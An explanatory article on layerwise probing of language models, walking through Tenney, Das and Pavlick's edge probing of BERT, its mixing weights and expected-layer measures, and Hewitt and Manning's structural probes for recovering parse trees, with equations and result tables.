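# Layerwise probing: locating linguistic properties in the layers of language models

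## What layerwise probing measures

Layerwise probing is a method for locating linguistic information inside a language model. A researcher runs sentences through a trained model, saves the vectors that each layer produces, and trains a small classifier on one layer's vectors at a time to predict a property of the words, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher then uses the scores from all the layers to make a layer map, a statement of which layers encode which properties.

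The best-known layerwise probing results are for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that parts of speech come lowest in BERT's layers, followed by sentence structure, then semantic roles and coreference. Older language software carried out the same tasks in roughly this order, and Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this the pipeline hypothesis. Judging the hypothesis takes care because "encoded at layer 12" can mean at least three different things.

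### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a list of numbers called the word embedding, or layer 0. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "start" has the same embedding in "a fresh start" and "to start a business".

The layers above layer 0 are processing blocks stacked on one another. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 and the larger has 24. Each layer produces one hidden vector per token, with 768 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention carries information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, which is how "a" and "fresh" affect the vector for "start". A small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then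 transforms each token's vector separately.

For layer maps the important detail is that a transformer layer adds to its input and does not replace it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the layer's input plus its attention output. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Applying it repeatedly shows that the vector at layer 12 equals the word embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes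 it. They saw hints that some components do delete, by adding the negative of what is already there.

If layer 3 computes that "start" is a noun, the vector at layer 12 will normally still contain that information, even if layers 4 to 12 do nothing further with it. A high probing score at layer 12 is therefore no evidence that layer 12 computed the part of speech.

### The probe and its score

The classifier is the probe. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, set out the procedure in three steps: train the main model on its own task, use it to extract a vector for each word, and train a classifier on those vectors to predict something else. The simplest probe is linear. It computes

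$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell + b)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the possible labels, and only $W$ and $b$ change during training. With 34 part-of-speech labels and 768-number vectors, that comes to 26,146 trainable numbers. The researcher fits them on sentences that people have labelled by hand, then scores the probe on sentences left out of the fitting.

The main model's parameters stay frozen while the probe trains, because changing them would alter the vectors under study. Tenney, Das and Pavlick froze BERT for this reason. They wanted to describe the representations that BERT's original training had produced, and an unfrozen encoder could have rearranged those representations to suit the probing task.

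Researchers report either accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. Take 100 pairs of expressions of which 10 refer to the same thing. A probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90% and has found nothing. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the true pairs that it finds:

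$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The probe that always predicts "no" gets an F1 of zero. A probe that predicts "yes" eight times and is right six times has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67, although its accuracy is 94%.

Neither number means much without a baseline. Tenney and colleagues found that a probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, where its only input is the context-free embedding. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a score of 90% at layer 5 would show very little about that layer.

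### The properties, on one sentence

Six properties recur in layer maps. All of them apply to the sentence "Disney bought Pixar because it wanted a fresh start."

| Property | Words given to the probe | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "start" | noun |
| Constituent | "a fresh start" | noun phrase |
| Dependency | "Pixar" and "bought" | object of the verb |
| Entity type | "Disney" | organisation |
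| Semantic role | "bought" and "Disney" | agent (the buyer) |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | same thing |

Parts of speech are the oldest of these. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace a list of eight to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC. Constituents and dependencies both describe sentence structure, either by grouping words into phrases or by linking each word to the word it depends on. Semantic roles look similar to dependencies but stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Disney is the buyer in both "Disney bought Pixar" and "Pixar was bought by Disney", although Pixar is the grammatical subject of the second. Resolving coreference can require knowledge of the world, because grammar alone would allow "it" to mean Pixar.

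These tasks are easier than the full versions that a parser or a coreference program has to solve. In the format that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) use in *What do you learn from context?*, the relevant words are already marked, so the probe only has to predict their label and doesn't have to identify "a fresh start" as a phrase. They warn that the scores are therefore not comparable with those of systems that must also find the words.

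Before neural networks took over, the classical pipeline handled such tasks with separate programs run in a fixed order, each adding labels that later programs could use. A standard configuration of Stanford CoreNLP, a widely used toolkit, splits the text into tokens and sentences, tags parts of speech, reduces words to their dictionary forms, recognises named entities, parses the sentence and finally resolves coreference. The order varies somewhat between descriptions of the pipeline. CoreNLP recognises entities before it parses, while Tenney, Das and Pavlick list parsing before entities and then add semantic roles, which this configuration lacks. Both put parts of speech early and coreference last, so agreement with "the classical order" is a fairly loose test only for the tasks in between.

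### Three meanings of "encoded at layer 12"

The statement that a property is encoded at layer 12 may mean that the information is present in that layer's vectors, that a particular kind of probe can extract it, or that the model uses it at that layer. These claims can differ greatly.

Suppose a 24-layer model processes "start", which may be a noun or a verb. At layer 0, the vector for "start" is identical in both cases, so a probe cannot use it to tell them apart. By layer 4, attention has added information from the neighbouring words, and two of the vector's numbers encode the part of speech. They have the same sign for a noun and opposite signs for a verb. A linear probe cannot fully recover this distinction, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best line classifies three of the four groups correctly, while a probe with its own hidden layer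 can classify all four.

At layer 5 the model adds a third number, positive for nouns and negative for verbs, so a linear probe now succeeds. Suppose that no later layer deletes this number, but only layers 6 to 8 use it. A researcher with a nonlinear probe would place the noun–verb distinction at layer 4, and one with a linear probe would place it at layer 5. Both would still find it at layer 12, even though the model stops using it after layer 8.

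Presence has a peculiarity that makes it a poor basis for a layer map. Information theory measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, cite the data processing inequality: where $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$,

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

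Each layer of a frozen model is a fixed computation on the layer below, so the full set of vectors at layer 12 cannot contain more information about a sentence's structure than the full set at layer 0. A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. When probe scores rise with depth, it is because information has moved into the vectors the probe receives or has taken a form the probe can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw file data. The dump contains more information, but a person on the savannah could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph.

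A probe directly measures whether a property P can be extracted from a layer's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain something that predicts P, provided the probe has not simply memorised its labels. Failure is much weaker evidence that P is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded. Neither result shows whether the model uses P. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and they list "the model uses P" among the claims that probing cannot support. Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave much the same warning about their own BERT results. Testing whether the model uses P requires changing the vectors and observing the effect on its output.

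The literature has often blurred these distinctions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, found authors describing good scores as signs of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the terms. According to Davies and Khakzar, much of the work makes the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The "start" example is a counterexample if "represents" means either that the property is present or that the model uses it.

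### Origins, 2015 to 2018

According to Belinkov, the first studies of this kind appeared in 2015, when Arne Köhn and Abhijeet Gupta's group trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which have no layers to compare. Alain and Bengio introduced the comparison across layers in work on image recognition. They trained linear classifiers at many points in a network and likened them to thermometers placed at different locations. In the image model ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

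Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same image classes that the network had been trained to recognise, so their improvement towards the output is not very surprising. Language models are not trained to output parse trees, so there is no comparable reason for a syntactic score to peak at the top layer. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a rising score does not prove that the model has learned anything.

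Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues applied the method to translation models with two layers in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. These models were LSTMs, an older design that processes words one after another. Layer 1 gave better part-of-speech scores than layer 2, although adding the second layer improved the translations. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) extended the work to four-layer encoders and added semantic tags, which distinguish, for example, "herself" in "Sarah bought herself a book" from "herself" in "Sarah herself bought a book". They reported the following accuracies for English sentences in models that translate into Arabic or Spanish.

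| Layer | Part of speech, Arabic model | Part of speech, Spanish model | Semantic tags, Arabic model | Semantic tags, Spanish model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| 4 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

Belinkov and colleagues concluded that higher layers are better for semantics and that lower layers tend to be better for parts of speech. Their results support the semantic claim reasonably well, since layer 4 beat layer 1 by a statistically significant margin for every target language except Chinese. The evidence for the part-of-speech claim is weaker, since accuracy peaked at layer 1 for three target languages but at layer 4 for the other two, Spanish and French. Nearly all of the gain comes between layers 0 and 1, and the later differences are less than a point. Giving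 every word its most frequent tag scores 91.95% on parts of speech, about as well as any layer, compared with 82.0% on semantic tags.

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared three language models: a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Part-of-speech accuracy was around 97% in all three, and was highest at the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Results for constituents were best at the same layer or a higher one, with an F1 near 80%, compared with 18.1% for static embeddings. Results for coreference were best near the top. These three quite different architectures showed roughly the same order that was later reported for BERT.

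Peters and colleagues, however, did not train a probe for coreference. They adjusted the pronoun's vector for its local phrase, then picked the earlier noun with the most similar vector among those that matched the pronoun in number. This found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases at the best layers, compared with 47% for choosing the first noun that matched. Placing coreference in higher layers than constituents therefore meant comparing the score of a similarity-based method with that of a trained classifier.

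Layerwise probing, which people now associate with Ian Tenney and John Hewitt, is a family of procedures. Tenney's edge probing trains a small nonlinear network to label one or two spans of words, and for BERT the network drew on several layers at once. The structural probe of Hewitt and Christopher Manning instead fits a linear map under which distances between word vectors approximate distances in a parse tree, and it gives a separate score for each layer. Belinkov's review treats any such score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's data. The procedures also differ in how they identify a layer. Tenney's BERT study uses an average over all the layers, while structural probe studies usually report the single layer with the best score.

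## Edge probing: how Tenney, Das and Pavlick mapped BERT

Edge probing started as a method for comparing whole language models. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney and colleagues put eight kinds of linguistic annotation into one format so they could train the same small probe on all of them and compare BERT with its predecessors. Three of the paper's authors, Tenney, Das and Pavlick, then used the probe to compare BERT's layers.

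### Eight tasks in one format

An edge is a span of words, or a pair of spans, with a label. In "Disney bought Pixar because it wanted a fresh start", the span "a fresh start" has the label "noun phrase", and the pair "bought" and "Disney" has the label "agent". Edge probing turns a parse tree or a set of coreference links into a list of such edges, and the probe predicts each edge's label independently.

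The Disney sentence illustrated six of the eight tasks. The other two are semantic proto-roles and relation classification. Proto-roles break up a role such as "agent" into yes-or-no attributes. For "Mary pushed John", one attribute is whether Mary was aware of the pushing. Relation classification is the task of identifying how two things in a sentence are connected. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the correct label for "burst" and "pressure" is cause and effect.

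The tasks also differ in their data. Parts of speech, constituents, entity types, semantic roles and coreference all use OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, while each of the other three tasks uses its own, smaller dataset. The training data has 2.1 million labelled words for parts of speech, but only 7,600 labelled pairs for proto-roles and 6,900 for relations. OntoNotes marks only the mentions that refer to the same thing, so Tenney and colleagues made the negative examples for coreference by pairing all the other mentions. Some of the distance between two tasks on a layer map may therefore come from differences between their datasets.

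All eight tasks use micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions for every label before computing precision and recall, so common labels count for more. About two-thirds of the semantic-role examples are core roles, which cover who did what to whom and depend closely on syntax. Most of the rest are roles such as purpose and cause. With BERT-large, context raised F1 from 76.3 to 94.6 on core roles, but only from 76.9 to 86.9 on the others. The layer reported for semantic roles therefore mostly reflects the more syntactic core roles.

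### The probe

The probe receives the vectors of the tokens inside the marked spans and nothing else. It first shrinks each vector to 256 numbers with a linear projection:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $k$ (1 or 2) identifies the span. Each span has its own projection because the probe may need different information from a verb than from its argument.

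Next, the probe reduces each span to a single vector. It computes a score for every token in the span, turns the scores into weights $a_i^{(k)}$ with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum:

$$r^{(k)} = \sum_{i \in \text{span } k} a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}$$

After training, the probe might put most of the weight on "start" in "a fresh start". Even part-of-speech tagging needs this step, because the tokeniser may split a single word such as "pineapples" into two tokens.

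Finally, the probe joins the span vectors and passes them through a small neural network with two layers:

$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma\big(W\,\text{MLP}([r^{(1)}, r^{(2)}]) + b\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives each label its own probability between 0 and 1, so several labels can be true of one edge, as proto-roles require. For tasks with one span, the probe leaves out $r^{(2)}$.

The probe receives only the vectors for the spans it classifies, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT. To decide whether "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing, for example, it gets only the vectors for those two words. With word embeddings alone, the probe can learn only which pairs of words tend to do so. If it does better with vectors from higher layers, attention must have added useful information from elsewhere in the sentence.

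Tenney and colleagues designed the probe to have limited expressive power, but it is much larger than a linear classifier. With BERT-large, each projection has 262,400 trainable parameters, about ten times as many as the linear part-of-speech probe described earlier. The edge probe is also nonlinear, so it may detect a property at a lower layer than a linear probe would, as in the earlier example of "start".

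### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

The vector $e_i$ need not come from a single layer. Tenney and colleagues let the probe average all the layers, using a technique from ELMo, an earlier language model built from LSTMs. For a task $\tau$ and a token $i$, the probe's input is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\tau = \text{softmax}(a_\tau)$$

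The mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and sum to one, and $\gamma_\tau$ rescales the weighted sum. For BERT-large this adds only 26 trainable numbers per task, one for each of the 25 layers from 0 to 24 and one for the scale. The probe learns them together with its other parameters, while BERT stays frozen.

Mixing the layers improved the probe's scores. On constituents, the probe reached an F1 of 80.1 when Tenney and colleagues gave it BERT-large's top layer joined to the word embeddings, and 87.0 when they gave it a mixture of all the layers. They attributed such gains to intermediate layers, which seemed to hold the most relevant information. The BERT study then used the learned mixing weights as evidence of where that information lies.

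Its summary of the weights is the centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the mixing weights:

$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose a four-layer model has mixing weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for layers 0 to 4. The centre of gravity is 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5.

Very different weights can have the same centre of gravity. In the four-layer model, it is 2 if all five weights are equal, and also 2 if layer 2 has all the weight. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights are from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

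$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\big((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This is zero for equal weights and grows as the weight concentrates on fewer layers. For BERT-large, equal weights give a centre of gravity of 12, so a value near 12 may mean only that the probe weights the layers about equally. Mixing weights can also be misleading because they don't account for the length of each layer's vectors, as *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) warns.

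### Cumulative scores and the expected layer

Mixing weights describe a single probe with access to every layer, so they can't show how many layers the probe needs to label an example correctly. Tenney and colleagues decided against measuring this with a separate probe on each layer, the method Alain and Bengio had used, for two reasons. The information about a span may be spread across several layers, so that no single layer is enough. BERT may also discard information at higher layers, in which case a low score at layer 20 would not mean that earlier layers lacked it.

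They trained a series of cumulative probes instead. The first sees only layer 0, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last mixes all 25. That comes to 200 probes for the eight tasks on BERT-large. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in F1 when that layer becomes available:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

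$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

Here is the calculation for an invented task on a four-layer model.

| Layers available | F1 | Gain | Layer number × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | |
| 0–1 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0–2 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0–3 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0–4 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.13 | 0.19 |

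The expected layer is 0.19 / 0.13 = 1.46. This is roughly the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, averaged over the examples that it solves only with context. The average leaves out the 80% of examples that the probe solves at layer 0 and the 7% that it never solves. A much harder task with scores of 0.50, 0.58, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63 would have the same expected layer.

Small changes near the top have a large effect on the expected layer, because the formula multiplies each gain by its layer number. If the scores for layers 1 to 3 stayed the same, a last score of 0.94 would raise the expected layer from 1.46 to 1.64, and a last score of 0.92 would lower it to 1.25. Tenney and colleagues did see scores drop, particularly in the last one or two layers, and suggested that a new layer can add distracting features that the probe overfits to.

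Cumulative scoring also hides any loss of information, because every probe keeps its access to the lower layers. For example, *Derivational Probing* (2025) combined the expected layer with Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and found that the accuracy of the recovered parse trees levelled off around BERT's middle layers. Earlier studies, which probed one layer at a time, had found a decline towards the top. *Derivational Probing* attributes the difference to averaging over all the layers up to the one in question. Cumulative probes can show where a property becomes available, but finding out whether it remains available requires probes on single layers.

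### The results for BERT-large

The F1 scores in the table come from the edge-probing paper's test sets, and the two layer averages come from the BERT study, which used development sets.

| Task | F1, word embeddings only | F1, all layers mixed | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 5.7 | 13.8 |
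| Entity types | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 79.6 | 85.8 | 9.9 | 12.7 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 |

Tenney and colleagues described a natural progression from parts of speech to constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and then coreference. The expected layers follow this order exactly. The centres of gravity do too, except that dependencies are slightly above semantic roles. Coreference is well above the other four tasks on both measures.

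Entity types fit the order less well, because the paper's abstract places them after parsing but their expected layer is lower than that of dependencies. Tenney and colleagues found that layer 1 was enough for many entity examples, while others needed far more layers. They suggested that the gains in later layers might come from fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation.

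Proto-roles and relations come late by expected layer, but they have lower centres of gravity than constituents. Their mixing weights are close to equal, which pulls the centre of gravity towards 12, and their gains are spread over nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues concluded that syntactic information is easier to localise than semantic information. They left open whether BERT represents these semantic properties poorly or the properties are inherently hard to localise.

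The expected layer is easy to misread when a task's gains are spread over many layers. Suppose a task makes 30% of its gain at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps over layers 2 to 24. Its expected layer is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 13 = 9.4, the same as for relations, yet layer 9 adds no more than any other layer after the first. It would be a poor description of such a result to say that relations are encoded at layer 9.

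In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found that, across all eight tasks, the pipeline order had a correlation of 0.93 with the expected layer but only 0.32 with the centre of gravity. The second correlation rises above 0.85 when proto-roles and relations are excluded. The claim that both measures show the same order therefore holds fairly well for the six more familiar tasks but poorly for the full suite.

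The expected layer also describes a very different share of the examples from task to task. Word embeddings alone give an F1 of 88.1 on parts of speech, so the expected layer of 3.4 is based on a gain of only about nine points. The total gain is less than five points for entity types but 26 for relations, so the average for relations is based on a much larger share of the examples. One extra point of F1 at layer 24 would move the expected layer from 3.4 to about 5.5 for parts of speech, but only from 9.4 to about 9.9 for relations.

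### Early gains and late weights

The two measures give very different depths for the same task. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Niu and colleagues report that the gain is largest at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks.

Tenney and colleagues explained the early gains by shortcuts. The probe can guess many examples from shallow statistics, although hard ones may need many layers. The ELMo results in the edge-probing paper give this some support. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's context-free vectors for each word and its neighbours. Adding one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap between the context-free vectors and the full model, averaged over the tasks, and adding two closed 79%. With two, the probe did as well on constituents as it did with the full model. If BERT's early layers bring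 in mainly nearby words, most of the gain on such tasks should come early.

Coreference, proto-roles and the non-core semantic roles depended more on distant words. So another possible explanation for the order of the tasks is that coreference comes late because its spans are often far apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) pursued that possibility in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*. They confirmed the experimental findings on BERT-base but disputed that the findings show a pipeline.

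On relation classification, giving the probe the words in the sentence, without their order, captured more than 70% of the gain from using ELMo. A word like "caused" often reveals the relation. A gain on this task may therefore mean only that the vectors for "burst" and "pressure" contain a clue from elsewhere in the sentence.

Some of the improvement may not require training. In another test on ELMo, Tenney and colleagues randomized all the weights above the word vectors. The probe still scored significantly better than it did with the word vectors alone, although the trained weights accounted for over 70% of the total improvement. They did not report this test for BERT, so the share of BERT's early gains that comes from the architecture is unknown.

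Tenney and colleagues noticed that the highest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. This makes sense in a residual stream. If layer 3 adds the information needed to classify most examples and layer 12 adds what the hardest ones need, the vector at layer 12 will normally contain both. A probe with access to every layer can then score best by giving layer 12 the most weight, even though a probe limited to layers 0 to 3 would do nearly as well.

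There are thus two defensible answers to where BERT-large encodes part of speech. The first few layers are enough to tag most of the words that need context, but a probe that can use every layer relies most on the middle ones. Researchers who give a single number in a layer map need to specify which of these it measures.

### The smaller BERT

BERT-base, with 12 layers, showed the same general order. Tenney and colleagues also described a "stretching effect", in which the information for a task tends to concentrate at the same relative depth in both models. Information found around layer 6 of the smaller model should appear around layer 12 of the larger one. Relative depth is therefore often more informative than layer number for comparing models of different sizes.

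The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. This also counts against one simple explanation of the order, that each task needs a fixed number of processing steps and both models take those steps as early as they can, because the tasks would then appear at the same layer numbers in both. *Derivational Probing* found something similar within syntax. Phrases such as "a major stir" had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, and the expected layers were slightly higher in BERT-large than in BERT-base.

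### "He smoked Toronto"

Individual sentences need not follow the averages, which are taken over thousands of examples. Tenney and colleagues collected the predictions of all the cumulative probes on OntoNotes sentences, which have annotations for five of the tasks. Most words were uninteresting because the predictions were correct from the start, so the researchers used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences.

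One of these begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". "Smoked" means "beat" here, and "toronto" is a sports team. With only the lowest layers available, the entity probe labels "toronto" as a geopolitical entity, the category for cities and countries, which is sensible from the word alone. By layers 2 to 3, according to Tenney and colleagues' poster on the study, the semantic-role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing being smoked. The entity probe's label then changes from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7.

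Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggested that BERT works out the semantic role first and then uses it to revise the entity type. A strict pipeline could not do this, because it would settle entity types before semantic roles.

The probes show when the answers changed, but not why. "Playoffs" and "hits" are strong clues to a sports team, and attention could have brought them into the vector for "toronto" without using the semantic role. The probes at different depths were also trained separately, so part of a change between two layers may come from the probes. To show that the role led to the revision, a researcher would have to alter the information about the role and see whether the entity type changed too.

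A second sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a television network. The text is in lower case, so no capital letters mark the phrase as a name. At first the probes label "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part-of-speech probe switches to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity probe switches from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The semantic-role probe starts to label "china today" as the agent in layers 6 to 9. These revisions happen in roughly the classical order, unlike those for "toronto".

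Tenney and colleagues wrote that BERT "often" departs from the pipeline order on individual examples. A few sentences chosen for their ambiguity can't establish how often this happens, but they do show that BERT need not process a particular sentence in the order given by the averages.

### The limits the authors set

Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory. They studied one encoder, BERT, and wrote that further work would have to determine whether the trends hold more generally. An early follow-up, *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though both are closely related to the original.

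Because probing cannot show how BERT uses the information, Tenney, Das and Pavlick also recommended combining probes with behavioural studies, which test what a model does with carefully chosen inputs. Their measurements establish only the order in which a particular probe can extract the labels, averaged over particular datasets. Taken literally, the title *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* suggests more than this, since the later stages of a software pipeline use the results of earlier ones.

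## Structural probes: finding parse trees layer by layer

In edge probing's dependency task, the probe receives two words that the annotation already links and only has to name the type of link. A model could score well on this without representing which words belong together. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, set the harder task of recovering the whole unlabeled parse tree from a single layer's vectors. Repeating this for every layer produces a different kind of layer map, which locates syntax at the layer where the recovered trees are most accurate.

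### Distances in a tree

The structural probe uses a table of distances between words to represent a parse tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them in the tree. In "it wanted a fresh start", both "it" and "start" depend on "wanted", while "a" and "fresh" depend on "start". The path from "it" to "fresh" goes through "wanted" and "start", so the distance is 3.

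| | it | wanted | a | fresh | start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| wanted | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| fresh | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four pairs at distance 1 are the four links of the tree, so the table is enough to redraw it. Distance in the tree can differ a lot from distance in the sentence. "Wanted" and "a" are neighbours but two links apart, while "wanted" and "start" are directly linked despite the two words between them. The difference is starker in "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from Hewitt's companion essay, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*. "Store" comes immediately before "was" but is four links away from it. "Chef", which names the person who is out of food, is one link from "was".

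### From vectors to a tree

A hidden vector holds much besides syntax, so there is little reason to expect the raw distances between vectors to match such a table. The probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix $B$, which can preserve the directions that matter for syntax and shrink the others. It then takes the squared distance:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The entries of $B$ are the probe's only trainable numbers. Hewitt and Manning fit them to sentences that people had parsed by hand, minimising the average error over all pairs of words:

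$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance in the tree and $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sentence's length, so dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating. Each layer has its own $B$, which is used for every sentence.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it gave better results, and they left the reason open. One possible reason is that squared lengths add up along perpendicular directions. In the example, each link can have its own direction, with "wanted" at (0, 0, 0, 0), "it" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "start" at (0, 1, 0, 0), "a" at (0, 1, 1, 0) and "fresh" at (0, 1, 0, 1). "It" and "fresh" differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, which matches the table, as do the squared distances for all the other pairs.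 Unsquared distances cannot reproduce this table in any number of dimensions, because "start" would have to lie exactly halfway between "wanted" and "a", between "wanted" and "fresh", and between "a" and "fresh", which is impossible for three different points.

The researcher turns the predicted distances into a tree by computing a minimum spanning tree. The procedure links the closest pairs first and skips any link that would close a loop, until it has connected all the words. Suppose that for "it wanted a fresh start" the probe predicts 0.8 for "it" and "wanted", 0.9 for "fresh" and "start", 1.1 for "a" and "start", 1.3 for "wanted" and "a", 1.6 for "wanted" and "start", and more for every other pair. The first four links connect the whole sentence, so the tree wrongly attaches "wanted" to "a" instead of "start".

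Three of the four links are correct, which gives an undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) of 75%. This score depends only on the links that are in the tree. Hewitt and Manning's second measure, the distance correlation, compares the rank order of the true and predicted distances from each word to all the others, so it also reflects pairs that are far apart.

Neither measure shows which of two linked words depends on the other. To determine this, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe, with its own matrix, to predict a word's depth (the number of links between it and the root of the tree) from the squared length $\lVert B h_i \rVert^2$. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. "Wanted" has depth 0, "it" and "start" have depth 1, and "a" and "fresh" have depth 2.

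### Where the scores peak

Hewitt and Manning tested the probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus. They chose four baselines that should be unable to parse. The simplest links every word to the next one. The second applies the probe to ELMo's context-free word vectors. The third replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all those vectors in the sentence, where a vector's weight halves with each word of distance. The last passes the context-free vectors through an LSTM layer with random, untrained weights.

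| Vectors | Correct links (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Correct root (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, context-free | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| ELMo, context-free, averaged | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| ELMo, context-free, random LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
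| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

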